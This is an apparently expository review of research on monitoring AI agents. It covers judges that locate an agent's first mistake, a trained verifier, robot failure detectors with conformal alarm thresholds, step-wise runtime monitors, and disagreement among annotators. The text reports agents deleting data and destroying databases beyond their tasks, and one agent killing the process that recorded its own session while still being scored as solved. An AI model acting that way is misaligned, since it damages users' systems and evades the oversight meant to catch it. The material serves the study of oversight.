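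The kinds of mistake also suggest that early errors lead to later ones. The judges classified 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as new and the rest as consequences of earlier ones. In the last third, only 39% were new. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, make up 45% of all mistakes but 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors make up 35% of all mistakes but 46% of first mistakes. A developer who set priorities by counting errors would therefore spend too much time on bad commands and too little on the reasoning and planning behind them.

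### After the first mistake

Among runs with a first mistake, the agent never solved the task in 69.5%, never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%, and kept going without correcting it in 72.6%. The researchers call this combination the failure signature, but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of the runs. If the three were independent, they would occur together in about 19% (0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726). The signature is therefore more a list of common problems than a description of how a run typically fails.

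The relationship between noticing a mistake and recovering from it varied by domain. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task in 72%. Terminal agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task in only 19%. Science agents tended to miss their mistakes and fail, although there are few runs to judge by. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test can expose an error that the agent's own reasoning missed, and a passing test can confirm the repair. Part of the difference may also be that the terminal tasks were harder, because recovery here means solving the task.

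Within a domain, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they noticed. Terminal agents recovered 18% of the time if they noticed and 16% if they didn't. The overall rates above, 72% and 19%, don't fall between the rates for these groups, so they must come from somewhat different samples. Agents mostly noticed a mistake only after an error message, and caught one unprompted in about one run in seven. The researchers argue that catching the first mistake early would make agents more reliable. That may be true, but these figures suggest that agents would also need help repairing it.

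Allowing agents more rounds doesn't help much. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 45.5% of coding tasks with a limit of 20 rounds and 47.1% with a limit of 40, and that raising the limit to 150 or more brought no further improvement. Across five models, 22% of the steps in solved runs were ineffective, compared with 40% in unsolved runs.

In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself, so a monitor can't rely on the end of a run to reveal the failure. Final steps are, if anything, somewhat more likely to be wrong than average steps, since about 89% of terminal steps and 95% of software steps are correct.

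An agent can also do damage and still pass the task. In an audit of all the runs, a judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the annotators had marked 54% as correct steps. In one run, the agent killed the process recording its own session, and the benchmark scored the task as solved. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 of the solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action. That is at most about 1% of solved runs, but neither the benchmark's score nor a search for the first mistake would reliably find them.

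### Whether a run went wrong, and where

The researchers gave six general-purpose models the whole trace and asked for the first mistake, or −1 if there was none. Because −1 means the model found no mistake, the same answers give both a detection score and a localization score. The last row of the table, which isn't from the study, shows the F1 score for reporting a mistake in every run without reading any of them.

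| Judge | Exact step, software | Exact step, terminal | Exact step, science | Detection F1, software | Detection F1, terminal | Detection F1, science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% | 65.1 | 88.1 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% | 63.7 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% | 42.8 | 88.2 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% | 69.9 | 87.2 | 80.0 |
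| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% | 64.9 | 85.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% | 65.0 | 82.4 | 70.1 |
| Always reports a mistake | – | – | – | 67.5 | 85.7 | 54.3 |

The researchers conclude that detecting failure is much easier than locating it. The best detection scores are about 70 in software and 88 in terminal use, but no judge found the exact step in more than a third of the flawed coding runs. GPT-5.5, for example, caught 82% of the flawed software runs but found the first mistake in only 22%.

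However, the detection scores make the judges look better than they are. In software, only GPT-5.5 beat the rule that always reports a mistake. In terminal use, four of the six judges did, by less than 2.5 points. Scores are higher in terminal use largely because 75% of those runs contain a mistake, compared with 51% in software. In science, where only 37% of runs contain a mistake, the judges beat the rule by a wide margin.

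The judges also err in opposite directions on software runs. GPT-5.5's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 55% of the sound runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of them but missed 68% of the flawed ones. On terminal runs, every judge flagged at least half of the sound runs, and GPT-5.5 flagged about 80%. Some of these flags may be reasonable, since a run without a labelled mistake may still have failed its task.

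This difference in caution also affects localization. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact step in 7.2% of the flawed software runs, about a third of GPT-5.5's score. But a judge can't name the right step in a run it considers sound. Among the flawed runs that each judge flagged, Claude named the right step in about 23% and GPT-5.5 in about 27%. Most of the gap therefore comes from how readily each judge reports a mistake.

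Many answers that missed the labeled step were close to it. GPT-5.5's score on software runs rose from 21.9% to 48.7% when answers within three steps of the label counted as correct. A developer could often start from such an answer and find the error by reading a few steps in either direction.

Several things could explain the high scores in science. The runs are short, and GPT-5.5's 63.2% is only 24 out of 38 runs. The annotators also saw suggestions from language-model judges. They were told to check every step themselves, but the suggestions may have biased some labels toward the answers such judges tend to give.

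The researchers state that, within each domain, errors are also harder to locate in longer runs. Their paper still has a placeholder, "Extended Data Fig. X", where the evidence should be, and an empty bracket in its discussion where the recovery rates should be. Comparing domains can't show whether the claim is true. The flawed terminal runs are longer on average than the software runs (35 steps against 28), but most judges located the mistakes in the terminal runs more often.

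Li and colleagues' results with CodeTracer partly support the idea that errors are harder to locate in longer runs. With GPT-5, the F1 for finding the steps that contributed to a failure fell from 52.7% on easy runs to 40.1% on hard ones, which are generally longer. But the hard runs also involve harder tasks, and accuracy on LongRCA Bench didn't fall steadily with length.

### Training a small verifier

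The researchers also trained a verifier, Scout, to mark every step of a run as correct or incorrect. It is based on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters, small compared with the six judges. They trained it only on runs from software and terminal use, so that they could use science runs to test whether the skill transfers.

The annotators had labeled the steps but hadn't explained their labels, so the researchers showed Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and had it write an analysis of every step. They kept an analysis only if its verdicts matched all the labels. This produced 2,416 examples, and Scout learned to imitate the analyses for 1,904 of them.

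A second stage used reinforcement learning. For each run, Scout wrote four analyses of its own, and a formula scored their verdicts against the labels. Training then raised the probability of the analyses that scored above the average of the four and lowered the probability of the others.

The choice of formula matters because most steps are correct. Let R(c) be the share of correct steps that Scout marks as correct, and R(i) the share of incorrect steps that it marks as incorrect. Averaging the two would give half marks to an analysis that approves everything. The researchers multiply them instead, and add a smaller reward for the right verdict on the whole run. For a run with a mistake, the reward is

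r = 0.7 × R(c) × R(i) + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if Scout reports that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. Take a run of 30 steps, three of them wrong.

| Scout's verdicts | R(c) | R(i) | Average | Product | Reward r |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Every step incorrect | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Two of the three errors found, three false alarms | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

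Without the term V, all four analyses of a run would score zero if none of them found a real error. Each score would equal the group's average, so Scout would learn nothing from that run. R(i) is undefined for a run with no mistakes, so Scout gets the full reward if it approves every step and nothing if it flags any.

The formula still leaves some incentive to approve everything. Of the full set of 2,416 runs, 55% have no labelled errors, so a verifier that always approved would earn an average reward of 0.55. Comparing analyses within each group reduces the problem, because on a flawed run any analysis that finds an error scores higher than one that approves everything.

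Some of the 1,328 training runs with every step marked as correct probably failed, because only about 800 of the study's 2,518 runs both solved the task and contained no labelled mistake. Scout may therefore have learned to approve several hundred runs that failed gradually.

The researchers set aside 258 runs, 207 from terminal use and 51 from software, to test how well Scout locates the first mistake. They say it does far better than the frontier judges and that the skill transfers to science. But their results tables cover only the six general-purpose judges and leave out Scout, so the size of Scout's advantage and how much of it carries over to science are unknown.

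### Picking the best of several runs

The published results for the verifier Scout come from best-of-N selection. An agent attempts the same task several times, Scout scores each run by the probability that it is correct, and only the highest-scoring run counts. This tests whether Scout can rank whole runs, which is closer to detecting a failure than to locating it.

The candidate runs come from a post by Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times. Each task in SWE-bench Verified has three runs, from a mix of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

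| Selection | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one run | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash as verifier | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, Scout raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points, while Gemini 3.0 Flash did slightly worse than picking a run at random. Scout's 90.2% success rate may be an average over several selections, since solving 80 of the 89 tasks would give 89.9% and solving 81 would give 91.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout beat Gemini 3.0 Flash by three tasks out of 500.

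Scout may also have had an advantage on Terminal-Bench, which supplied most of its training runs. The researchers kept the 258 localization runs separate from the training data but don't say whether the same tasks appear in both training and selection. If they do, Scout could have learned what correct solutions to those tasks look like, which would help it choose between runs without making it better at judging runs on unfamiliar tasks.

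The verifier in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) had no special training and used the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet it reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench and 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scout is about three tasks ahead on one benchmark and one task behind on the other.

An ordinary judge gives each run its single most probable score, and 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench end in a tie. Kwok and colleagues instead calculate the expected score from the probabilities that the model assigns to 20 possible scores. Suppose the model gives run A a 60% chance of scoring 15 and a 40% chance of scoring 10, and run B a 60% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of 18. An ordinary judge scores both as 15. The expected scores are 13 and 16.2, so run B wins.

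In one task, agents had to speed up a database query without changing its result. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The other never checked its query against the original database. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the omission but described it in mild terms, and a coarse score can easily fail to reflect mild criticism.

With 20 score probabilities instead of one, the successful run scored higher in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1%. With three criteria combined, the share was 78.3%, compared with at most 76.4% for any single criterion. General-purpose judges are therefore weak at detecting failure partly because of how their answers are collected.

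### Information inside the judge

Zheng and colleagues tested linear probes on Who&When in October 2026, and their results suggest that a judge model's internal activations can contain information about the faulty step that is missing from its answer. A probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations at the end of each step. Training adjusts the weights so that the labelled step gets a high score. In a new run, the highest-scoring step is the probe's prediction.

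A probe can extract the information, but it doesn't improve the model's own poor answers. Zheng and colleagues therefore developed a second method, grafting, which works on attention heads, the parts of a language model that draw information from earlier text. They first find up to five "locator" heads whose attention most often falls on the labelled step in the training runs, then up to five "writer" heads that contribute most to the step number in the model's answer.

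On a new run, the method selects the step that receives most of the locator heads' attention. It then adjusts the writer heads so that the model is more likely to answer with that step's number. The method needs labels to choose the locator heads, but not to diagnose a new run.

The table gives step accuracy for the smallest and largest of the seven models tested.

| Model and kind of team | Best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
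|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, assembled teams | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, assembled teams | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Magentic-One | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Magentic-One | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |

Grafting beat the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and kind of team, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Single comparisons are much less certain because the scores correspond to test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. For the 7B model on Magentic-One, the gain from grafting is one run.

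The results also strengthen the suspicion that the probes partly learned where annotators tend to place errors. The probe on the smallest model did nearly as well on Magentic-One as the probe on a model 14 times its size, although the smaller model presumably captures far less of what happens in the run. Both probes may rely partly on simple clues, such as which agent is acting or how far the run has progressed. Grafting doesn't rule this out, because it uses the same labels to choose its locator heads. Training a probe only on each step's position and agent would show how much of the probes' accuracy these clues explain.

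The scores may also be somewhat too high. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of two points in every layer of each model but don't explain how they chose which one to report. If they picked the probe that did best on the test runs, part of its lead is due to chance.

The largest model probed has 7 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were tested only with prompts, so it is still unknown whether frontier judges also have information about the faulty step that their answers leave out.

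## Raising the alarm while the agent is still acting

The judges and verifiers in the software and science tests read each run from beginning to end. A monitor meant to stop a robot before it drops a glass has only the steps so far, and at every step it has to decide again whether to stop the robot.

False alarms therefore add up over a run, as they do for a judge that reads a trace step by step. An operator needs to limit false alarms per run, which is much stricter than applying the same limit to each step.

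An alarm becomes less useful as the run goes on. Suppose a false alarm wastes two minutes of a supervisor's time, and a correct alarm early in the run saves 20 minutes. Raising the alarm is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 2/(2 + 20), or about 9%. Late in the run, a correct alarm may save only four minutes, which raises the break-even point to 2/(2 + 4), or about 33%. Once the damage is done, an alarm can't prevent it. Waiting for better evidence therefore makes an alarm less useful, but mistakes often take many steps to become visible.

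### Learning from successful runs only

Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations, which are nearly all successful. Failures are rarer and too varied to list in advance. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a method that learns from successes alone. It scores how unusual the current situation is, then compares the score with a threshold that changes during the run.

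The researchers tried several scores based on the robot's observations, its planned actions or both. The most consistent was logpZO, which uses a network f trained to turn observations from the demonstrations into random noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. For a new observation O, the network estimates the matching noise as Z = O + f(O), and the score is the squared length of Z. A familiar observation should give typical noise and a moderate score, while an unfamiliar one tends to land far from the centre of the distribution and score high.

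The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a rod and passing a hammer between two arms. On a real two-armed robot, the tasks were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Xu and colleagues also changed the conditions by moving the simulated camera 10 cm mid-run, pulling at the real towel while the robot was folding it, or swapping the cleaning towel for a green one the robot had never seen.

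Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so a detector that always or never raises the alarm gets 50%. FAIL-Detect reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures average the results of the best-performing score in each setting, so a developer who had to choose one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The real-robot figure comes from only 20 to 50 runs per setting, compared with 1,000 or more in most of the simulations.

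The threshold had a large effect on when the alarm came. An earlier method, STAC, draws 256 possible action plans at each step and measures how much they disagree with the previous step's plans. It adds up this disagreement over the run and compares the total with a constant threshold. Because the total grows during every run, a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms late in a run is hard to reach early. Xu and colleagues replaced the constant threshold with their changing one. The table gives times in simulation steps, under ordinary conditions.

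| Task | Average time to complete the task | STAC's alarm, constant threshold | STAC's alarm, changing threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Square nut | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Hammer transfer | 469 | 655 | 313 |
| Tool assembly | 480 | 662 | 295 |
| Can placement | 116 | 384 | 306 |

With the constant threshold, the average alarm came after a successful robot would already have finished. The changing threshold fixed this on three of the four tasks and improved accuracy on those three, but on can placement the alarm was still late and accuracy fell. STAC was also too slow for the real robot, since it needed 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO.

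### A conformal threshold by hand

FAIL-Detect sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successful runs to limit the false-alarm rate. It splits these runs into two groups, using the first to compute the average score at each moment and the second to measure how far a successful run's score can rise above that average.

Suppose each run has three moments, and the average scores in the first group are 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The score peaks in the middle because grasping an object is always a little unusual. The second group has nine runs. For each one, take the largest amount by which its score rises above the average at any moment, and sort the results:

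0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1.

A false-alarm rate α of at most 20% requires the value at position (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8, which is 0.7. Adding 0.7 to the average at each of the three moments gives thresholds of 1.7, 2.7 and 2.2. A new run that scores 1.2, 2.4 and 2.5 raises the alarm at the third moment, because 2.5 is above 2.2. Its score of 2.4 is below the threshold at the second moment but would have raised the alarm at the third.

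The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new run is successful and comes from the same conditions as the nine, its largest rise is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It exceeds the eighth value only if it takes the ninth or tenth place, which has a probability of 2/10. Since the calculation uses the largest rise in each run, the limit applies to the whole run, however many times the monitor checks. (FAIL-Detect usually also widens the band at moments when successful runs vary more.)

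A stricter limit needs more runs. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5%, which takes at least 19 runs in the second group. On the real robot, that group had 12 to 23 runs. With 12 runs, even a threshold at the highest value cannot guarantee a limit below 1/13, or about 8%.

Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, and even a useless score would stay within the false-alarm limit. The limit holds only while conditions stay the same. If new lighting raised every score in the example by 0.8, the smallest of the nine rises would be 0.9, and all nine successful runs would set off the alarm.

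Much the same happened on the real robot. When the researchers changed the starting conditions but kept thresholds set under ordinary ones, most scores flagged far too many successful runs, and in some cases nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues point out that these successes were often slow or jerky and might deserve a warning. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but someone has to collect those runs first. In simulation, the thresholds still worked well when the camera moved, so the size of the problem depends on how strongly the robot reacts to a change.

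### Reading the internal features of a robot's controller

A vision-language-action model is a single large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It can attempt tasks it has never practised, so a monitor that treats everything new as a failure would be of little use. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) instead trains one detector on both successes and failures from several tasks and tests it on different tasks.

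SAFE reads the model's internal features just before the model turns them into an action. In one version, a small network scores the features at each moment from 0 to 1, and SAFE adds up the scores. The other uses a network with a memory of earlier moments. The training labels apply only to whole runs, so every moment of a failed run counts as an example of failure. SAFE again uses conformal prediction on successful runs to set the alarm threshold.

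The simulated tests used three models on household tasks. The tests on a real robot arm covered 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. Training excluded three of these 13 tasks. The table shows the ROC-AUC, with the simulated results averaged over four combinations of model and benchmark.

| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
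|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAFE, sum of scores | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| SAFE, with memory | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| Similarity to stored examples | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.595 |
| logpZO, adapted | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.644 | 0.522 |

SAFE's advantage in simulation is mostly on new tasks. On the real robot, the better version's score falls from 0.868 to 0.642 on new tasks, and the adapted logpZO is close to chance. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures had less in common.

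The simulator could also have made failures too easy to detect. In one benchmark, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until time is up, so a detector could separate the two perfectly just by counting elapsed time. For the results above, the researchers cut all runs of a task in that benchmark to the length of its shortest run.

To judge the timing, people watched recordings of the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. SAFE often raised the alarm earlier. With one model, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first moment of the run. The robot had hardly moved by then, so although Gu and colleagues may be right to call this forecasting, the detector could instead be recognizing difficult starting positions or tasks. That would help an operator decide whether to start a run, but not when to interrupt it.

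SAFE's false-alarm limit also weakened on new tasks. The share of successful runs that passed without an alarm was close to the promised level in two of five settings and lower in the other three. This is the same failure as with the green towel, except that the task changed instead of the scene.

### What the 2026 robot detectors changed

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) attributes SAFE's mistimed alarms to its labels. If a robot works normally for ten seconds and then misses a cup, SAFE labels those ten seconds as failure too. FailureSpot uses labels for each moment, but these take a lot of work to produce by hand, so it first trains on automatic labels computed from the size of the planned movements and how much they change from one plan to the next. People then label only the runs on which the detector is least certain.

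Ma and colleagues report better detection of both failed runs and failed moments with three models. However, unusually small movements can mean that the robot has frozen, and unusually large ones that it has lost control. FailureSpot combines the measurements in a weighted sum, which can't rise for both, so the human labels probably have to correct the automatic ones in one of these cases.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) deals with changing conditions. The researchers added runs with cluttered scenes, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions to both the training and calibration data. The table gives the F1 score for failed runs, averaged over false-alarm settings from 0.1 to 0.9.

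| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always reports failure | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |
| SAFE | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| SAFECAST | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four test settings. On the real robot with π0, however, both did worse than a rule that calls every run a failure. The scores in the table are averages that include strict detector settings, which miss many failures, so an operator who picked a good setting could do better. But picking one requires runs from the new conditions, which the operator doesn't have.

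Other detectors avoid some of SAFE's requirements. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failed runs, and it introduces a measure that scores alarms on both accuracy and earliness. *Foresight* (2026) needs no access to the controller's internal features, because a separate model predicts the effects of the robot's actions. That model is slow, which limits its use for fast movements. The false-alarm limit still depends on calibration runs that match the conditions of use.

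### Before, during and after a run

Software agents leave a written trace, so a monitor can apply the same features to a partial or complete run. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tests auditors at three points. Before a run, the auditor sees only the agent's configuration and has to find tools or permissions that the task doesn't need. During a run, it gets the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the trace and predicts whether the run will fail. Afterwards, it gets the whole trace and has to detect the failure or find the decisive step.

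The first test covers 1,187 configurations. The best auditor, a language model, reached an F1 of 0.695, compared with 0.601 for flagging every permission as unnecessary. In one of the six sources, the necessary tool always came first in the list, so flagging everything after the first item gave a perfect score. In the last test, GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step in 45.2% of 126 Who&When runs by assembled teams, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45% to 50%.

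CatchBench tests early warning on 376 coding runs from SWE-Gym, half of them failures, and 660 customer-service conversations from τ-bench. Averaged over four points in each trace, including its end, the best auditor's ROC-AUC was 0.818 on the coding runs and 0.645 on the conversations. On the complete trace alone, the best scores were 0.850 and 0.665. The 0.850 came from a lucky random initialization. The same detector averaged 0.774 over 20 initializations, and a more stable detector averaged 0.824.

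On the coding runs, early warning seems to work almost as well as detection afterwards. The best early-warning auditor already reached 0.813 with the first quarter of the trace. Zhao and colleagues set 0.70 as the bar for a warning, and no auditor reached it at any point on τ-bench. These auditors use the links between steps and counts of steps and events, but don't read the text. That may explain part of the difference, because an agent that refunds the wrong item can leave a trace with the same counts and links as one that refunds the right item.

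### A gain that came from the length of the run

Some of the auditors use dependencies, which link a step to the earlier steps it relied on. In a coding run, an edit may depend on the agent having read the file. If failed runs have fewer or more unusual links, a monitor could use that as a warning sign. But the failed SWE-Gym runs are also shorter, and shorter runs have fewer links. The analysis therefore has to measure how much the links improve the model's predictions after accounting for the run's size.

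The answer depended on how the model used size. In the table, a linear model assumes that risk rises or falls steadily with size, while a flexible model fits a curve. All figures are ROC-AUCs.

| Information used | Coding, first quarter | Coding, whole run | τ-bench, first quarter | τ-bench, whole run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Size, linear | 0.637 | 0.655 | 0.626 | 0.616 |
| Size, linear, plus dependencies | 0.738 | 0.803 | 0.625 | 0.662 |
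| Size, flexible | 0.794 | 0.824 | 0.621 | 0.629 |
| Size, flexible, plus dependencies | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.621 | 0.674 |

On complete coding runs, dependencies add 0.147 over a linear control but subtract 0.005 from a flexible one (95% interval −0.026 to +0.015). The gain over the linear control apparently came from the dependencies capturing a nonlinear pattern that the linear model couldn't fit.

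For example, suppose runs of 10, 30 and 60 steps fail 80%, 20% and 50% of the time. A linear model based only on length can rank these runs from shortest to longest or the reverse, so it always misplaces at least one group. Adding any feature that distinguishes 30-step runs from 60-step runs will then improve the ranking, even if that feature contains no information beyond length.

On complete τ-bench conversations, dependencies still give a gain of 0.045 over the flexible control (interval 0.008 to 0.083). But before the end of a run, Zhao and colleagues found no clear gain over this control in either dataset. They chose this control after seeing the linear results and call the analysis exploratory.

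Another problem with the strong early result on coding is that cutting a trace at 25% requires knowing its final length. A 40-step run contributes its first 10 steps and an 80-step run its first 20, so the size of the excerpt reveals the length of the whole run. There is no way to tell at step 10 of a live run whether it is a quarter or an eighth complete. Zhao and colleagues warn that a good score at 25% isn't a real-time alarm. Since size alone reaches 0.794 at that point, much of the apparent early warning may be unavailable to a live monitor. A fairer test would cut every run after the same number of steps, much as the SAFE evaluation compared robot runs at equal times.

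### Cheap monitors and exact checks

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors that work step by step and learn only from healthy runs. The tests covered 2,823 runs, including about 1,000 with failures that Dubey injected. The agents used small open models or Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind current models. At each step, the main monitor predicts measurements of the agent's text, uncertainty and tool use. The difference between the predicted and actual measurements is called the surprise, z.

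A single surprising step may mean little, so the monitor adds up surprises above an allowance κ:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − κ).

Suppose κ is 1, the alarm threshold is 2, and five steps have surprises of 0.8, 1.5, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.7. The sum after each step is 0, 0.5, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.2, so the alarm comes at the fifth step even though no single surprise reached 2. The calculation takes less than a millisecond per step.

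The monitor needs time to add up evidence, and many failed runs end too soon after the mistake. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of traces from another project, it caught only 4.8% of failed runs at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy ones. Of all the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the mistake. The monitor caught about half of the 7% that continued for at least nine steps.

It also had to be calibrated to each agent's normal behavior. When it was calibrated on one model and tested on another, it flagged 75% of the second model's healthy runs and had a ROC-AUC of 0.527. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the ROC-AUC to 0.885. In a small set of runs with natural failures, it caught one of three fabricated results and flagged 36% of the healthy runs.

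Dubey then added exact checks, which need no calibration. One uses the tool results the agent received to recompute the total it reported. Another, a coverage check, tests whether the agent made every required tool call. On 120 runs, the checks and the monitor compared as follows.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Checks without coverage | 60% | 0 of 63 |
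| Checks with coverage | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a second set of 120 runs is the better test. In that set, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The tasks suit this approach because each has a total to recompute and a known list of required calls. There is much less to check exactly when an agent writes a report or negotiates with a customer.

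The most useful checks also come late. The software can't recompute the agent's total until the agent has stated it, so the alarm comes after the work is finished but before the user receives the answer. That is early enough for a calculation, but it would be too late for an agent that had already deleted files or sent a payment.

### Whether the alarms improved outcomes

The FAIL-Detect and SAFE experiments measured only detection. Nobody stopped or corrected the robot when the alarm went off, so they can't show how many failures a warning would have prevented. In the earlier experiment where a robot arm called GPT-6 Astra for help, the gain was too small to rule out chance.

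Dubey tested ways to repair failed runs. When a check failed, the software returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Some agents simply tried again, while others also received a message. The table covers 55 failed runs, with three repair attempts per method for each run.

| What the agent received | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---:|
| Nothing, only another attempt | 16% |
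| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The finding, with its numbers | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without numbers | 45% |

Naming the failed check worked best, and only that message was still significantly better than another attempt after correcting for the number of comparisons. Nearly half of the messages with numbers included the correct total, so the agents evidently didn't need the answer. It is less clear whether leaving it out helped, because 45% and 36% differ by only about five runs.

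Across all 120 runs, repair with the best message raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. Another attempt without a message would have raised it to about 60%, so roughly a third of the gain came from retrying the flagged runs. No correct run got worse, because the checks never flagged one. The monitor's false alarms would have sent about one in six correct runs back for repair, which might have spoiled some of them.

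Alarms from the monitor rarely led to a successful repair. In a separate test of 25 runs with five kinds of injected failure, every alarm triggered a repair attempt, but the only agents that recovered were four of the five that had drifted from their goal. When a tool was broken, retrying returned the same broken result. When an agent was stuck in a loop, the alarm at least ended the run after 10 steps instead of 30.

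## Whether the labels are right: disagreement and planted errors

A localization score measures agreement with a reference label, so a doubtful label can make a good diagnosis look wrong. Annotators may interpret the same run differently. Benchmarks also define the target step differently, so two careful annotators following different definitions can choose different steps even when they agree on what happened.

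### One run, several correct labels

Suppose a team of agents has to book a refundable hotel room for two nights, for at most $300 in total.

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Passes on all the requirements |
| 2 | Booking agent | Searches for one night by mistake |
| 3 | Booking agent | Notices, and searches again for two nights |
| 4 | Booking agent | Records nightly prices as totals, although the listings say "per night" |
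| 5 | Booking agent | Opens the cancellation terms |
| 6 | Booking agent | Picks a non-refundable room at $190 a night, overlooking the terms |
| 7 | Booking agent | Sends its choice to the checker |
| 8 | Checker | Approves the choice, although its job is to check prices and terms |
| 9 | Booking agent | Pays for the room |
| 10 | Planner | Reports success |

Suppose also that the booking agent would have overlooked the refund terms even with the right prices. Correcting step 4 would then have led it to choose a cheaper room that was also non-refundable, while a correct choice at step 6 would have made the run succeed.

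| Definition | Label | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| First mistake (ProcessBench) | 2 | It is the earliest wrong step, even though the agent repaired it |
| Earliest unrepaired error (LongRCA) | 4 | The wrong price breaks the budget, and nobody corrects it |
| Earliest decisive error (Who&When) | 6 | It is the first step whose correction makes the run succeed |
| Point where failure becomes inevitable (TraceElephant) | 8 | The checker was responsible for catching the mistakes |

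LongRCA also requires the error to be decisive, but its annotators judge this by reading the trace, without rerunning anything, so they would probably accept step 4. TraceElephant's formula, taken literally, gives step 9, because the agents could still have changed their decision before paying. Each label identifies something worth fixing, but a judge that answers "step 6" would be right under only one of the four definitions.

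A judge may therefore score badly because nobody told it which definition to use. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on customer-service runs. The agent usually gave up in these runs, and by convention the label was the step where it did so. When they explained the convention to Mistral-Small-24B, an open model, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. It still did worse than always choosing the last step, which was right 88% and 67% of the time on the same two sets.

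### How far people agree

LongRCA's annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, who typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run. In the main round of annotation, 294 runs had more than one annotator, giving 310 pairs of labels. The two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of the pairs and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Only 31 of the 185 disagreements were near misses of five steps or fewer. When both annotators blamed the same agent, they chose the same step 59.0% of the time, but when they blamed different agents, the median gap between their steps was 42.

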